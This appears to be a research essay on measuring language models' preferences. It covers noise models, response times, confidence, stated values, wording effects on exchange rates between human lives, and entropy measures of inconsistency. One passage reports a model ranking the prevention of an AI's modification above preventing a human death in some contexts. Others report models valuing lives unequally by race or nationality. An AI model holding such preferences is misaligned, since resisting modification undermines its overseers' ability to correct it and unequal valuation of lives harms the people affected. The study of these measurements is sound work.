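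Current chat models seem to do the opposite of matching. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, four of them always picked the likelier letter, even when told to split two to one. Of the other two, GPT-6 Luna picked the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning did so in 46 of 3,840. Foster also read a sample of the reasoning from a separate game where the best strategy was to randomise. In some replies, the model worked out the correct mixture and then argued for a single action. Gemma 4 wrote "But since I have to pick one" in one reply, after acknowledging that it ought to be flipping a coin.

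This evidence is indirect, because the instruction concerned the models' own actions, not their beliefs about the world. Still, a model that gives the same answer every time when explicitly told to split its answers two to one is unlikely to match its answers to a belief that nobody has mentioned. Foster's results also show how an average can hide an order effect. When told to choose evenly, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the letter named in the instruction 51% of the time overall, but 35% of the time when that letter was listed first and 67% when it was listed second.

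Making the stakes ten times larger, so that X is better or worse by 100, would distinguish ordinary noise from the other two mechanisms. If ordinary noise causes Ben's split, his gap becomes 10 and his share goes to 98%. If his beliefs vary from one occasion to the next, or if he matches his answers to his belief, his split stays the same.

A researcher can separate varying beliefs from matching by keeping one run's reasoning fixed and sampling only the final answer many times. The answers will nearly always agree if the original split came from runs that reached different beliefs, but they will still split if the model is matching. Researchers can also track a model's leaning as it reasons, in a way that isn't possible with human subjects. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes measuring an agent's leaning towards each available action at up to 80 points in its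 reasoning for each decision, about 98,000 measurements in all.

### Can a model of the noise sort this out?

Someone who favours Thurstone's approach could reasonably reply to the example of Ann and Cal that the version Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own variance. An unusually high variance pulls an outcome's choice shares towards 50% against every other outcome, and fitting the model can reveal this pattern if there are enough comparisons.

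The reply is correct, but it leaves the overall scale arbitrary. If Cal's utilities and noise are both ten times Ann's for every outcome, the fit can't distinguish between them.

The reply helps much less with Ben. Suppose clinic Y is worth 50. If Ben holds the same belief of 0.55 on every occasion, clinic X is worth 51 to him each time, plus the usual noise, and its fitted variance is the same as for an outcome that is certain to be worth 51. If he is instead convinced on 55% of occasions that the treatment works and on the other 45% that it fails, X is worth 60 on some occasions and 40 on others, and its fitted standard deviation is about 10. So the variance measures how much the evaluation changes between answers, not how unsure the chooser is within any one answer.

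A large variance also doesn't show what caused it. The same standard deviation of 10 would appear if a language model interpreted the description of X in two ways, or if it answered as one character in 55% of runs and as another in the rest. The variance is a property of the outcome X, whereas these causes concern how the model arrives at a value for X.

We can learn a little more from Ben's choices by comparing X with outcomes whose value is certain. If he values X at 60 on 55% of occasions and at 40 on the rest, he will prefer it 55% of the time to anything worth between 40 and 60. If his valuations instead followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, that rate would fall steadily, from 82% against an outcome worth 42 to 24% against one worth 58. A constant rate across that range would therefore suggest two distinct evaluations, but it wouldn't show whether they came from two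 beliefs, two interpretations or two characters.

Assumptions about variance can even determine which preferences a researcher finds. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite Buschena and Zilberman's (2000) reanalysis of risky choices. The data favoured alternatives to expected utility theory when Buschena and Zilberman assumed equal noise in every choice, but none of the alternatives improved on the theory when they let the noise vary between choices.

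### Hard comparisons

Giving each outcome its own variance also leaves out any noise that arises from the comparison itself. Choosing between two phone plans that differ only in price is easy. It is harder if one has a lower monthly fee and the other has cheaper data, even if the overall difference in value is the same. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, express this by dividing the utility gap by a measure of how dissimilar the options are:

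P(X over Y) = G((U(X) − U(Y)) / d(X, Y))

U is utility, and G is an increasing function that equals one half at zero. For options described by a list of features, d is the sum of the absolute differences in value on each feature. If X is better on every feature, d equals the utility gap between the options, so the ratio of the gap to d is 1, its maximum. The more the advantages of one option offset those of the other, the closer the ratio is to zero.

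Shubatt and Yang illustrate this with options that have three equally important features. Option Y scores 3, 15 and 5, a total of 23. One alternative scores 10, 7 and 9, and another scores 3, 14 and 9, so both total 26 and are better than Y by 3. The first differs from Y by 7, 8 and 4, so d is 19 and the ratio is 3/19, or 0.16. The second differs by 0, 1 and 4, so d is 5 and the ratio is 3/5, or 0.6. With the version of G that they use in their simulations, a chooser would pick the first alternative over Y 54% of the time and the second 68% of the time, even though the utility gap is the same.

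The formula also implies that a model can almost always choose one option over another even when their values differ very little. For example, a model may always take $3,001 over $3,000 because the choice involves no trade-off, even if its preference for the extra dollar is weak.

Shubatt and Yang tested the idea by asking people to choose phone plans for a customer with a known pattern of use, so that one plan was always cheaper. When one plan was better on nearly every feature, people contradicted themselves on about 5% of repeated questions. For the hardest trade-offs, the rate was more than four times as high. The link between difficulty and inconsistency was just as strong after controlling for how much money was at stake, so closeness in value can't explain it. Choices between lotteries and between delayed payments showed similar patterns.

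They suggest that trade-offs make choices noisy because people may be unsure how much each feature matters, or may know the weights and still struggle to add everything up. The first reason is value uncertainty, which can therefore move a choice share towards 50% without changing the average utility gap. This is a serious concern for lists of outcomes like the one Mazeika and colleagues used, since a kayak and a fall in global poverty have almost no features in common. A researcher could measure the effect in a language model by constructing options from listed features, holding the total difference fixed and varying only how the advantages are spread. Buchanan and Foster's portfolios, which trade return against risk, would be a natural place to start.

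### Response times

Economists have also looked for information outside the choices themselves. People usually decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show how to use this to avoid assumptions about the shape of the noise. They assume only that a decision takes less time when the difference the chooser feels at that moment is larger. X then has the higher average utility if, at every time t,

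F_Y(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · F_X(t)

where p is the choice share of X, F_X(t) is the fraction of the X choices that the chooser has made by time t, and F_Y(t) is the same for Y. In other words, if we list a chooser's decisions from fastest to slowest and keep a running count, X must never fall behind.

The earlier example, in which X seems better than Y by 1 on 60% of occasions and worse by 2 on the other 40%, fails this test. The larger differences favour Y, so the fastest decisions all go to Y, which also has the higher average utility. Such lopsided noise is plausible. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe someone whose appetite for risk varies from day to day and who chooses between a sure $1 and a one-in-twenty chance of $20. The lottery has a slightly higher average utility because it seems much better on days when they are more willing to take risks, but they still choose the sure dollar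 60% of the time.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank preferences by strength. For each pair, the researcher finds the time by which a fraction (1 − p)/p of the choices of the more popular option have been made, where p is that option's share. For a 60% share, the fraction is two thirds. Because the noise is symmetric, a decision that takes exactly this long had a momentary difference of twice the average utility gap, so a shorter time means a larger gap. If one person faced both Ann's choice and Cal's, the two-thirds mark would come sooner for Cal's, and the researcher could tell that the two 60% shares came from different gaps. The method would not distinguish Ben from Ann if Ben's belief stayed at 0.55, because his expected gap is the same as hers.

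Other researchers already use response times in practice. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) combines response times with choices to estimate how people trade money against delay, and finds that including response times improves its predictions. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, by using human raters' response times as a sign of how strongly they prefer one answer to another.

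A language model takes about the same time to produce each token, so the nearest counterpart to human response time is the length of the model's reasoning. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson, 2025), 1,854 people and six reasoning models judged which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, which removed the easiest way to tell them apart, people took 31% longer. The models' reasoning grew by 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B).

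When Davidson averaged over decisions with the same combination of slurs, reasoning length correlated with human response times at 0.85 to 0.93. For individual decisions, the correlations were only 0.15 to 0.19. Some of that gap must come from the people, whose response times also depend on how fast they read and how carefully they take surveys. A researcher could apply the running-count test to a language model without these individual differences by asking it the same question hundreds of times and recording the number of reasoning tokens before each answer. The researcher would still need to check that shorter reasoning goes with larger utility gaps in the model, because Davidson's task asked for judgements under a given policy, not for the models' own preferences.

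Shubatt and Yang found that people took longer over difficult trade-offs even when the options differed in value by the same amount. A slow answer may therefore mean that the options are close in value, or that they are far apart in value but hard to compare.

### Confidence and the price of switching

A more direct approach is to ask choosers how sure they are. Economists define cognitive uncertainty as a person's own estimate of the chance that they failed to pick the best option. Ann and Cal would be nearly certain that X is better, while Ben, if he reported honestly, would give X only a 55% chance. Asking therefore seems to identify the one person whose split comes from uncertainty.

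Chambers and colleagues show that confidence can be a misleading measure of how well someone is choosing. In one of their examples, one option is worth 1 for certain, and the other is worth 100 with probability 0.02 and nothing otherwise. A chooser who can't tell them apart has to guess, and is 50% confident of having picked the better one. A chooser who can tell them apart always picks the risky option, because its expected utility is 2. This chooser has a higher expected payoff but is only 2% confident, because confidence, unlike expected utility, doesn't depend on how much better the chosen option could turn out.

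They prove more generally that less randomness, more confidence and a higher expected payoff don't always go together, and that any two can occur with the opposite of the third. All three go together under certain conditions, for instance if the chooser's information improves only by replacing signals that lead to the wrong choice with signals that lead to the right one, provided the original signals weren't misleading. Information that produces logit choice probabilities satisfies these conditions. Researchers who assume a logit have therefore already assumed that less random choices are also better informed and more confident, so they can't treat that pattern as a finding.

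They recommend asking how much someone would have to be paid to switch. In their framework, this payment, measured in utility, ranks situations in the same order as expected payoff. After choosing X, Ann and Ben would each switch for slightly more than 1 unit, while Cal would want more than 10. Asking both this question and the one about confidence would distinguish all three.

A researcher could ask a language model the same question, for example how many extra patients clinic Y would have to treat before the model changed its answer. The question should come in the same conversation as the choice, because a new conversation would discard the belief that led to the choice. If separate runs reach different beliefs, a run that concluded the treatment works will require 10 units to change its answer. The compensation also has to be in something the model values consistently, and money may not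 qualify.

### Choices and stated values

Instead of offering a choice between a car and $3,500, a researcher can ask what sum would be exactly as good as the car. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, choices and stated values both start from the same indifference point, but each has its own noise. If y is the sum on offer and y* is the sum at which the person is truly indifferent, then

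P(choose the money) = F_c(y − y*) and P(state a value below y) = F_v(y − y*)

F_c and F_v are the cumulative distributions of the noise in choices and in stated values. If a car is worth $3,000 to someone and the noise in their choices has a standard deviation of $2,000, they will choose $3,500 over the car 60% of the time. If the noise in their stated values has a standard deviation of only $500, 84% of those values will be below $3,500. The preference seems stronger when measured by stated values than by choices, even though it is the same preference.

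With stable preferences and symmetric noise, the two probabilities can differ but must fall on the same side of one half. Without symmetric noise, any combination is possible. For decades, researchers took gaps between choices and stated values as evidence that people don't have stable preferences. But only about 20% of 323 earlier experiments on risky choice clearly conflicted with stable preferences when tested against a range that allows for noise and differences between people. A stricter analysis of newer data, which linked each person's choices to the same person's stated values, rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of cases, so the looser test evidently misses many conflicts.

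The same-side condition applies to individuals, and experimenters can rarely ask one person the same question enough times to test it. With a language model, they can collect hundreds each of independent choices and independent valuations. The valuations also show the gap between options in meaningful units, which choice shares can't. If a model's median stated value for the car is $3,000, an offer of $3,500 is better by about $500, however noisy the model's choices are.

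That works only if the stated values are right on average, and Shubatt and Yang give reasons to doubt that they are. When people find an option hard to compare with a list of prices, their valuations move towards the middle of the list. In their experiment, people choosing directly between safer lotteries, such as a 94% chance of $4.75, and riskier ones, such as a 19% chance of $23.50, mostly took the safer ones. But they valued the riskier lotteries more when asked for an equivalent sum of money, and the safer ones more when asked what chance of winning $24 would be equally good. A researcher who asks a model for valuations should therefore ask in more than one unit and check that the answers agree.

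## How much depends on what the model takes the question to mean?

Researchers also express preference strength as an exchange rate, the number of units of one good that a chooser treats as worth one unit of another. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Critics replied in 2025 that GPT-4o may not have understood the question as a trade.

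### How choices become exchange rates

GPT-4o chose between outcomes such as saving 600 Christians or 500 Muslims from a terminal illness. Mazeika and colleagues used these choices to fit a utility for each outcome, and then fitted a curve to the utilities for each group:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

U(N) is the utility of saving N people from the group, ln is the natural logarithm, a is how steeply utility rises with the number of people, and b is the utility of saving one person. If two groups have the same a, but b is higher by g for one of them, saving one person from that group has the same utility as saving exp(g/a) people from the other.

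One advantage of an exchange rate over a single choice share is that rescaling all the utilities leaves it unchanged, because the gap g and the slope a are in the same units. But the exponential turns small differences in utility into large multiples. With a slope of 0.3, a gap of 0.3 gives a rate of 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 0.6 gives 7.4 to 1. A rate can also be high because the slope is low, meaning that the model's choices depend little on how many people are saved. With a slope of 0.1, a gap of 0.3 gives a rate of 20 to 1.

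### Two pieces of news or two exclusive outcomes

The prompt told the model that the options "describe observations about the state of the world" and asked which implied state it would prefer. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist argued that a model could take this as asking which of two pieces of news it would rather hear. The option of saving 600 Christians doesn't specify what happens to the 500 Muslims in the other option, who might survive anyway.

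Nostalgebraist first noticed that a choice can depend on how the model reads the question when GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, gave a 68% probability to receiving $30 over saving a Muslim from a terminal illness. The model explained that the money would be of direct benefit, and did not mention that the patient would die as a result. The 68% figure is unreliable. Mazeika tried the same prompt and found the model chose to save the person more than 95% of the time. When Nostalgebraist repeated it, OpenAI's service sometimes gave about 60% for the money and sometimes about 90% for saving the person, on identical input. The explanation is also weak evidence, since models often rationalise a choice after making it. But when Nostalgebraist rewrote the options to say that the patient would die if the model took the money, it chose to save the person more than 99.9% of the time, whichever option came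 first.

Nostalgebraist then reran the full exchange-rate experiments on GPT-4o with options rewritten in the same way. In one option, 600 Christians survive and 500 Muslims die, and in the other, the reverse happens. The table gives the value of one life from each group, relative to a Japanese life for nationality and an atheist life for religion.

| Group | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
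| Nigeria | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Atheist | 1 | 1 |
| Christian | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The rate fell from about 6.2 to 1.7 American lives per Japanese life, and from about 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives per atheist life. The order of the groups stayed the same. In the formula, g/a fell by roughly 70% for nationality and 80% for religion.

The size of the rates therefore depends heavily on the wording, but the reason is less clear. GPT-4o may have read the original options as news to compare rather than as a choice of whom to save. The new wording also repeats both numbers, which could make the model more sensitive to how many people live or die, raising *a* without changing how it values the groups. Or the explicit mention of deaths may have prompted it to treat people equally, as its training encourages. A researcher could test the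 news explanation by telling the model how common the illness and its treatment are in each country. This should change the rates if the model is comparing news, but not if it is deciding whom to save.

### How background beliefs can look like unequal values

Nostalgebraist used malaria to show why the difference matters. Suppose we hear that someone in Nigeria was saved from dying of malaria. Malaria is common there, so the surprising part is that the person was saved, which is good news. If the person is in the United States, the surprising part is that they had malaria at all, and we might reasonably worry about an outbreak.

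For illustration, suppose a chooser values every life at 1, wherever the person lives. The American news makes the chooser think an outbreak that would kill 100 people is 0.8 percentage points more likely, which is an expected loss of 0.8. The American news is therefore worth only 0.2, while the Nigerian news is worth 1. A researcher who thinks the chooser is deciding whom to save would conclude that it values a Nigerian life five times as much as an American one, when it values them equally but has different beliefs about malaria in the two countries. If the news made the outbreak seem more than one percentage point more likely, the American rescue would count as bad news.

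Mazeika pointed out that the experiment used terminal illness, not malaria. People die of terminal illness everywhere, so we learn almost nothing new from hearing that some Americans have one. This answers the outbreak example well, but a model might still think rescue is more likely in a country with better hospitals. To check for this, Mazeika's team had tried adding that the patients "would otherwise die", and Mazeika said the magnitudes were quite robust to the change. Nostalgebraist inferred from the released code that the published figure for nationalities came from the version without those words.

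### Mazeika's other replies

Mazeika said the team meant the model to compare states of belief. Each option is an observation, and the model evaluates what the world is probably like given that observation, relative to an assumed baseline. Adding that the other group dies changes which states of the world the options describe, so Mazeika would not expect exactly the same utilities.

This account of the experiment is coherent and allows both sets of rates to be correct. But it means that the original rates measure how welcome the news of a rescue is. They don't show that GPT-4o would let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person, which is how most readers would understand the published claim. Mazeika still considered it fair to say that the model valued lives from one country more than lives from another.

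Mazeika also argued that a choice between saving two groups of patients clearly implies that only one group survives. Nostalgebraist replied that this was hard to reconcile with the statement that the team had not designed the prompt to be exclusive. And if GPT-4o already understood the options as exclusive, saying so explicitly should not have changed the rates so much.

Mazeika's most important reply for current models was that the exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when the team let models reason before answering. Mazeika compared the two sets of answers to fast and slow thinking in people, and agreed that the models have no single utility function. Reasoning might help a model work out what the question means, or remind it that it should treat lives equally. Either way, the large rates describe how a model answers when it must respond immediately with one letter, whereas many current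 models normally reason first.

The answer format can matter as much as the description of the options. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about saving lives in the 11 countries from the exchange-rate experiment, using two rating scales. A four-point scale forced it to favour one country in each pair, and its answers produced a ranking. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking is largely a product of forced choice. That is plausible, but a model may also have learned that "No preference" is the proper answer to such questions. A harder test would offer more lives in one country than in the other and measure how large the difference must be before the model stops choosing "No preference".

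### What the robustness checks can show

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results depended on wording. They asked the questions in seven languages, including English, and changed capitalisation, punctuation and spacing. They replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and asked "Which of these choices would you select?" instead of asking which option the model preferred. They also put the questions in the middle of long software-engineering records. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted average utilities were highly correlated across all these versions.

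Like the accuracy of the fitted utilities in predicting choices, these correlations support a stable ordering but don't rule out large changes in magnitude. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1 under one wording, and another wording shifts each utility by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The two sets will correlate at about 0.96, because large differences, such as the one between an asteroid impact and a free kayak, barely change. But if two outcomes are 0.2 apart under the first wording, the second will reverse their order about a third of the time. The difference between two such shifts has a standard deviation of 0.42. If the gap between two groups changes by that much, an exchange rate based on a slope of 0.3 will change by a factor of about four.

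A correlation is also unaffected by the overall scale of the utilities. If a new wording doubled every utility without changing the noise, the correlation would be exactly 1, but choice shares would shift as much as if the temperature had been halved.

More importantly, these checks could not settle the dispute over whether models read the prompt as a question about news, because none of the changes stated what happens to the people in the other option. A model that reads the English prompt that way will probably read a faithful Chinese translation the same way, and so answer consistently in both languages.

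### Tests on newer models

In October 2025, a blogger applied a similar method to newer models and again found very unequal rates. GPT-5 valued most racial groups about equally but valued white people's lives only about a twentieth as much as the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued white people's lives an eighth as much as Black people's. Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that valued people roughly equally across race and sex. The pattern therefore extended beyond GPT-4o, although the new experiment had the same problem of interpretation.

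The immigration results are the most useful for understanding the effect of wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 placed "undocumented immigrants" at the top of the list and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, though the two phrases refer to essentially the same people. GPT-5's reported rates imply that it valued the same people roughly ten times as highly under the more sympathetic name. Different beliefs about base rates can't easily explain these differences. The models may be responding to the tone of the phrase, or to what it suggests about the person asking. Neither number can be taken as the value the model places on these people's lives.

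A larger test, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026), asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, or with no such task. The 50 outcomes involved human lives, money, animals, world events, AI capabilities and the model's own survival. Each model answered every pair ten times in each order and each context, and could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

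The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, close to the figure in the example above. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from being modified above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video-blog script, and for none in the other contexts.

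Exchange rates varied more. To calculate them, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 3.68. These rates are ratios of utilities, so they aren't directly comparable with the rates from the logarithmic curves. Some of the variation must be sampling error, because the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if the true rate is the same in every context. Ratios are especially unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero, which may account for some of the most extreme cases.

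A separate experiment compared the effects of changing the context and rewording the question. Llama 3.3 70B compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had better "vibes" or was more democratic. Changing the context significantly altered its choices in 37% of comparisons between contexts, against 10% for paraphrases and 5% for changes of temperature. Chance alone would produce about 5%. A model can therefore pass the usual paraphrase checks and still give different answers when the task changes.

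These differences may not be errors. Someone writing a Reddit post for a user may reasonably express what that user or the site's readers would prefer. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the context changed the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expected. If only the guess changed, the model was unsure whose preference the researchers were asking for, which is a form of wording uncertainty.

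The prompt with no task was no more neutral than the others. On average, its utility rankings differed from the rest more than those of any other prompt except the Reddit context. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) makes a similar point about the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person to save several. An earlier study had asked for "Yes" or "No" without stating what "Yes" would mean. The new study compared that prompt with three alternatives and found effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. Its author concludes that no version of the prompt gives privileged access to the model's underlying disposition.

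### Separating inconsistency from uncertainty

Averaging over several wordings gives a single choice share, but it hides whether the wordings agreed. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, introduced measures that keep the two sources of variation apart. They use entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is. For two options, with a probability p of choosing X, it is

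H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit for an even split. Let p_z be the choice share of X under wording z, and let p̄ be the average over all wordings. Then

total entropy = H(p̄)

entropy within wordings = average of H(p_z)

entropy between wordings = average of KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

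KL(p_z ‖ p̄) = p_z log₂(p_z / p̄) + (1 − p_z) log₂((1 − p_z) / (1 − p̄))

If the wordings have equal weight, the total entropy equals the entropy within wordings plus the entropy between them. Scherrer and colleagues define question-form consistency as 1 minus the entropy between wordings, so a model that answers every wording the same way scores 1.

Suppose a model chooses X 95% of the time under one wording and 25% under another. On average it chooses X 60% of the time, and its total entropy is 0.97 bits. The entropies under the two wordings are 0.29 and 0.81 bits, which average 0.55, so the other 0.42 bits come from the difference between wordings. A second model that chooses X 60% of the time under both wordings has the same average and total entropy, but none of its entropy comes from wording. The wording determines which option usually wins only for the first model.

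The researcher must decide how much weight to give each wording. If four users in five would use the first wording, the average share in the example rises from 60% to 81%. Scherrer and colleagues gave every wording equal weight because they had no good model of how people would ask.

Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in six forms, using three templates with the options in two orders, so any effect of option order counted as inconsistency. Small samples also make models look less consistent than they are. On the harder questions, Scherrer and colleagues took ten answers per form. With that many answers, a model with a 60% chance of choosing one option under every form would still appear to have about 0.06 bits of entropy between forms. This is small compared with the 0.42 bits in the example, but it matters when comparing models that are nearly consistent.

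### From the 2023 models to current ones

Scherrer and colleagues tested 28 models on 687 moral scenarios with an obvious answer and 680 without one. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, are now mainly of historical interest, but the results show why the decomposition is useful. Several small models were unusually uncertain in the obvious cases. Three from OpenAI gave fairly definite answers to each form of a question, but their answers changed between forms. Small models from Google and BigScience were consistent across forms but uncertain within each one. A clearer prompt might have helped the OpenAI models, but probably not the others.

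Most of the 2023 models were uncertain on the scenarios without an obvious answer. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on 302 of these scenarios, using the same six question forms and ten answers per form. Newer models were generally more decisive, and 19 of the 22 usually followed the moral rule at stake, such as the rule against breaking the law.

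A model that gives the same answer each time a question is repeated can still change its answer when the question is reworded. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, to take a clear position on subjective questions. When they repeated a question in the same words, the average entropy of the answers was only 0.01 to 0.02, out of a maximum of 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3, because they counted refusal as a third answer). When they paraphrased the questions, at least one of the four models was inconsistent on 155 of the 300. If the models' inconsistencies were independent and equally common, each model would have been inconsistent on about 17% of the questions.

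Carro and colleagues call their measure marginal action entropy, which is Scherrer and colleagues' term for the total entropy within and between wordings. But Carro and colleagues calculated it from repeats of a single wording, so it captures only the entropy within that wording. A value close to zero shows that a model almost always gives the same answer to that wording, but not whether it would give the same answer to a paraphrase.

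Sauter and Schirmer also changed the content of the scenarios by making the benefits of breaking the rule explicit, describing the victims' suffering more vividly, or replacing a stranger with a relative. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people, all three changes shifted human judgements too. Few people would call it inconsistent to do more for a relative than for a stranger, but it is less clear whether a model is being inconsistent when it changes its answer because the same suffering is described more vividly.

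The entropy decomposition can't settle such cases, because it assumes the researcher already knows which questions are equivalent. The dispute over exchange rates was partly about whether two versions of the options were equivalent. Nostalgebraist thought they were if the original question was about whom to save, in which case the different rates were a sign of inconsistency. Mazeika thought they described different states of the world, so a consistent model could give different rates.

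The decomposition also misses any ambiguity that all the wordings share. Suppose a model chooses X 95% of the time when the prompt clearly asks about news, and 25% of the time when it clearly asks whom to save. If it reads an ambiguous prompt each way half the time, it will choose X 60% of the time, both on that prompt and on every paraphrase that preserves the ambiguity. All 0.97 bits of entropy will appear as uncertainty within wordings, even though the model has a clear preference on each reading. To detect this, a researcher has to write a separate prompt for each reading and compare the answers with those to the original.

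## Can a model be unsure which outcome is better by its own lights?

A chooser can remain undecided even with a clear question and all the relevant facts. Someone may taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and still not think that either tastes better. Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. Some of their explanations predict different results when one option improves slightly, which researchers can test on a language model.

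### The small-improvement argument

In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a choice hard when each option is better in some relevant respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. The chooser may be ignorant of which option is better or whether they are exactly equal. The chooser may be indifferent because the options are exactly equal. Or the options may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Some philosophers instead attribute the difficulty to vagueness. "Tastes better" may have no precise boundary, just as "bald" seems to have none, so it may be neither true nor false that the tea tastes better than the coffee.

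The small-improvement argument is meant to rule out indifference. Let A be the tea, B the coffee, and A+ a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts step 3. So A and B are not equally good.
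5. Therefore A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

Step 4 assumes that "better" and "equally good" are transitive. Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, objects that the argument has no force unless we already trust transitivity more than the principle that one of the three relations always holds. Someone who trusts that principle more could give up transitivity instead and conclude that A equals B and B equals A+, even though A+ is better than A. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

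### Could the chooser just be ignorant?

Chang gives two main reasons to doubt that ignorance explains every hard choice. The first is that we have authority over some of our own judgements. If you have just tasted two drinks and can't decide which tastes better to you now, it is hard to see what information you could be missing. The same applies to some important choices, such as whether a week of severe pain would be worse for you than a year of moderate headaches.

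The second reason concerns choices where we don't have this authority. Chang's earlier paper, *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), describes a hiring committee that has read two philosophers' work closely, consulted other experts, and concluded that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for this conclusion and hasn't just failed to find a winner. Anyone who insists that one candidate must be better, or that they are exactly equal, has to explain why careful people so often wrongly conclude otherwise.

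Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on judging a particular pair. Suppose we raise the salary of a legal career one dollar at a time until the career becomes better than a career in philosophy. If a single dollar can never take it from worse to better, there must be some salary at which neither career is better. The two can't be equal at that salary. If they were, fifty cents less would make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would take it from worse to better.

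Epistemicists, who think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, reply that some particular dollar does make the difference. They think there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and an exact fragrance at which the tea becomes better than the coffee. On this view, Steps 1 to 3 can't all be true, and we accept them only because we mistake our ignorance of a ranking for the absence of one. No amount of tasting would remove this ignorance, so the fact that more information doesn't help is not evidence against their view.

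Epistemicists also argue from single words. If "creative" has a sharp boundary, a musician just above it is creative and a singer just below it isn't, so the musician must be more creative, however hard the comparison seems. The epistemicists' reply depends on the substantial assumptions that hard choices are cases of vagueness and that vague words have hidden boundaries. If both were true, there would have to be a fact about which drink tastes better to you that you could never detect, which is difficult to accept.

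Chang argues that some options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Mozart is clearly more creative than a terrible sculptor, so they are comparable. We can get from the terrible sculptor to Michelangelo through many small improvements, each in a single respect. If no such improvement can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too, even if none of the three usual relations holds between them. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as the sorites paradox does with "heap". The dispute matters little for experiments on choice, because a small improvement to one option need not settle the choice under either parity or incomparability. "Incomplete preferences" will cover both here.

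### What a small improvement should do to a choice

The small-improvement argument is about judgements, but experiments on language models mostly record choices. The difference matters because someone who doesn't know which option is better should still respond to a small improvement. Suppose Ben thinks it equally likely that A is better than B by 10 and that B is better than A by 10. The expected gap is zero, so improving A by 1, to A+, makes the expected gap 1 in favour of A+. Ben still can't say that A+ is better than B, since it may be worse by 9, but if he maximises expected utility he should choose it every time. This holds whether he is unsure about medicine or about ethics.

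A tie that persists after one option is slightly improved is therefore evidence against both exact indifference and ordinary uncertainty with precise probabilities. It could come from incomplete preferences. Someone allocating a kidney may consider a range of rates reasonable, rather than one exact rate, for weighing whether a patient has a dependent against years of life. If some of those rates favour one patient and some favour the other, a slightly longer life expectancy for one of them may not settle the choice.

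Imprecise beliefs have the same effect. Suppose Ben can say only that the probability that A is better is between 0.4 and 0.6. The expected gap is then between −2 and 2. A bonus of 1 on A moves this range to between −1 and 3, so there is still no clear winner. A bonus of 3 moves it to between 1 and 5, so A wins whichever probability in the range he uses.

The chooser could also be following a crude rule, such as ignoring small differences or taking the first option unless the other is clearly better. Researchers need to rule out such rules before concluding that a language model has incomplete preferences.

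### "Always pick A"

The best-known possible tie in a language model's preferences is the choice between a car and $3,000 described earlier. GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first, but it chose the same option in both orders when the amount was $1,000 or $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the "A" answers as a learned signal of indifference.

On pairs where models had no clear preference, they found that GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Each model tended to lean the same way across different pairs, as we would expect if it had a standard answer for ties. Their main evidence is that averaging the two orders made fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices. They call this strong evidence that order effects indicate neutrality.

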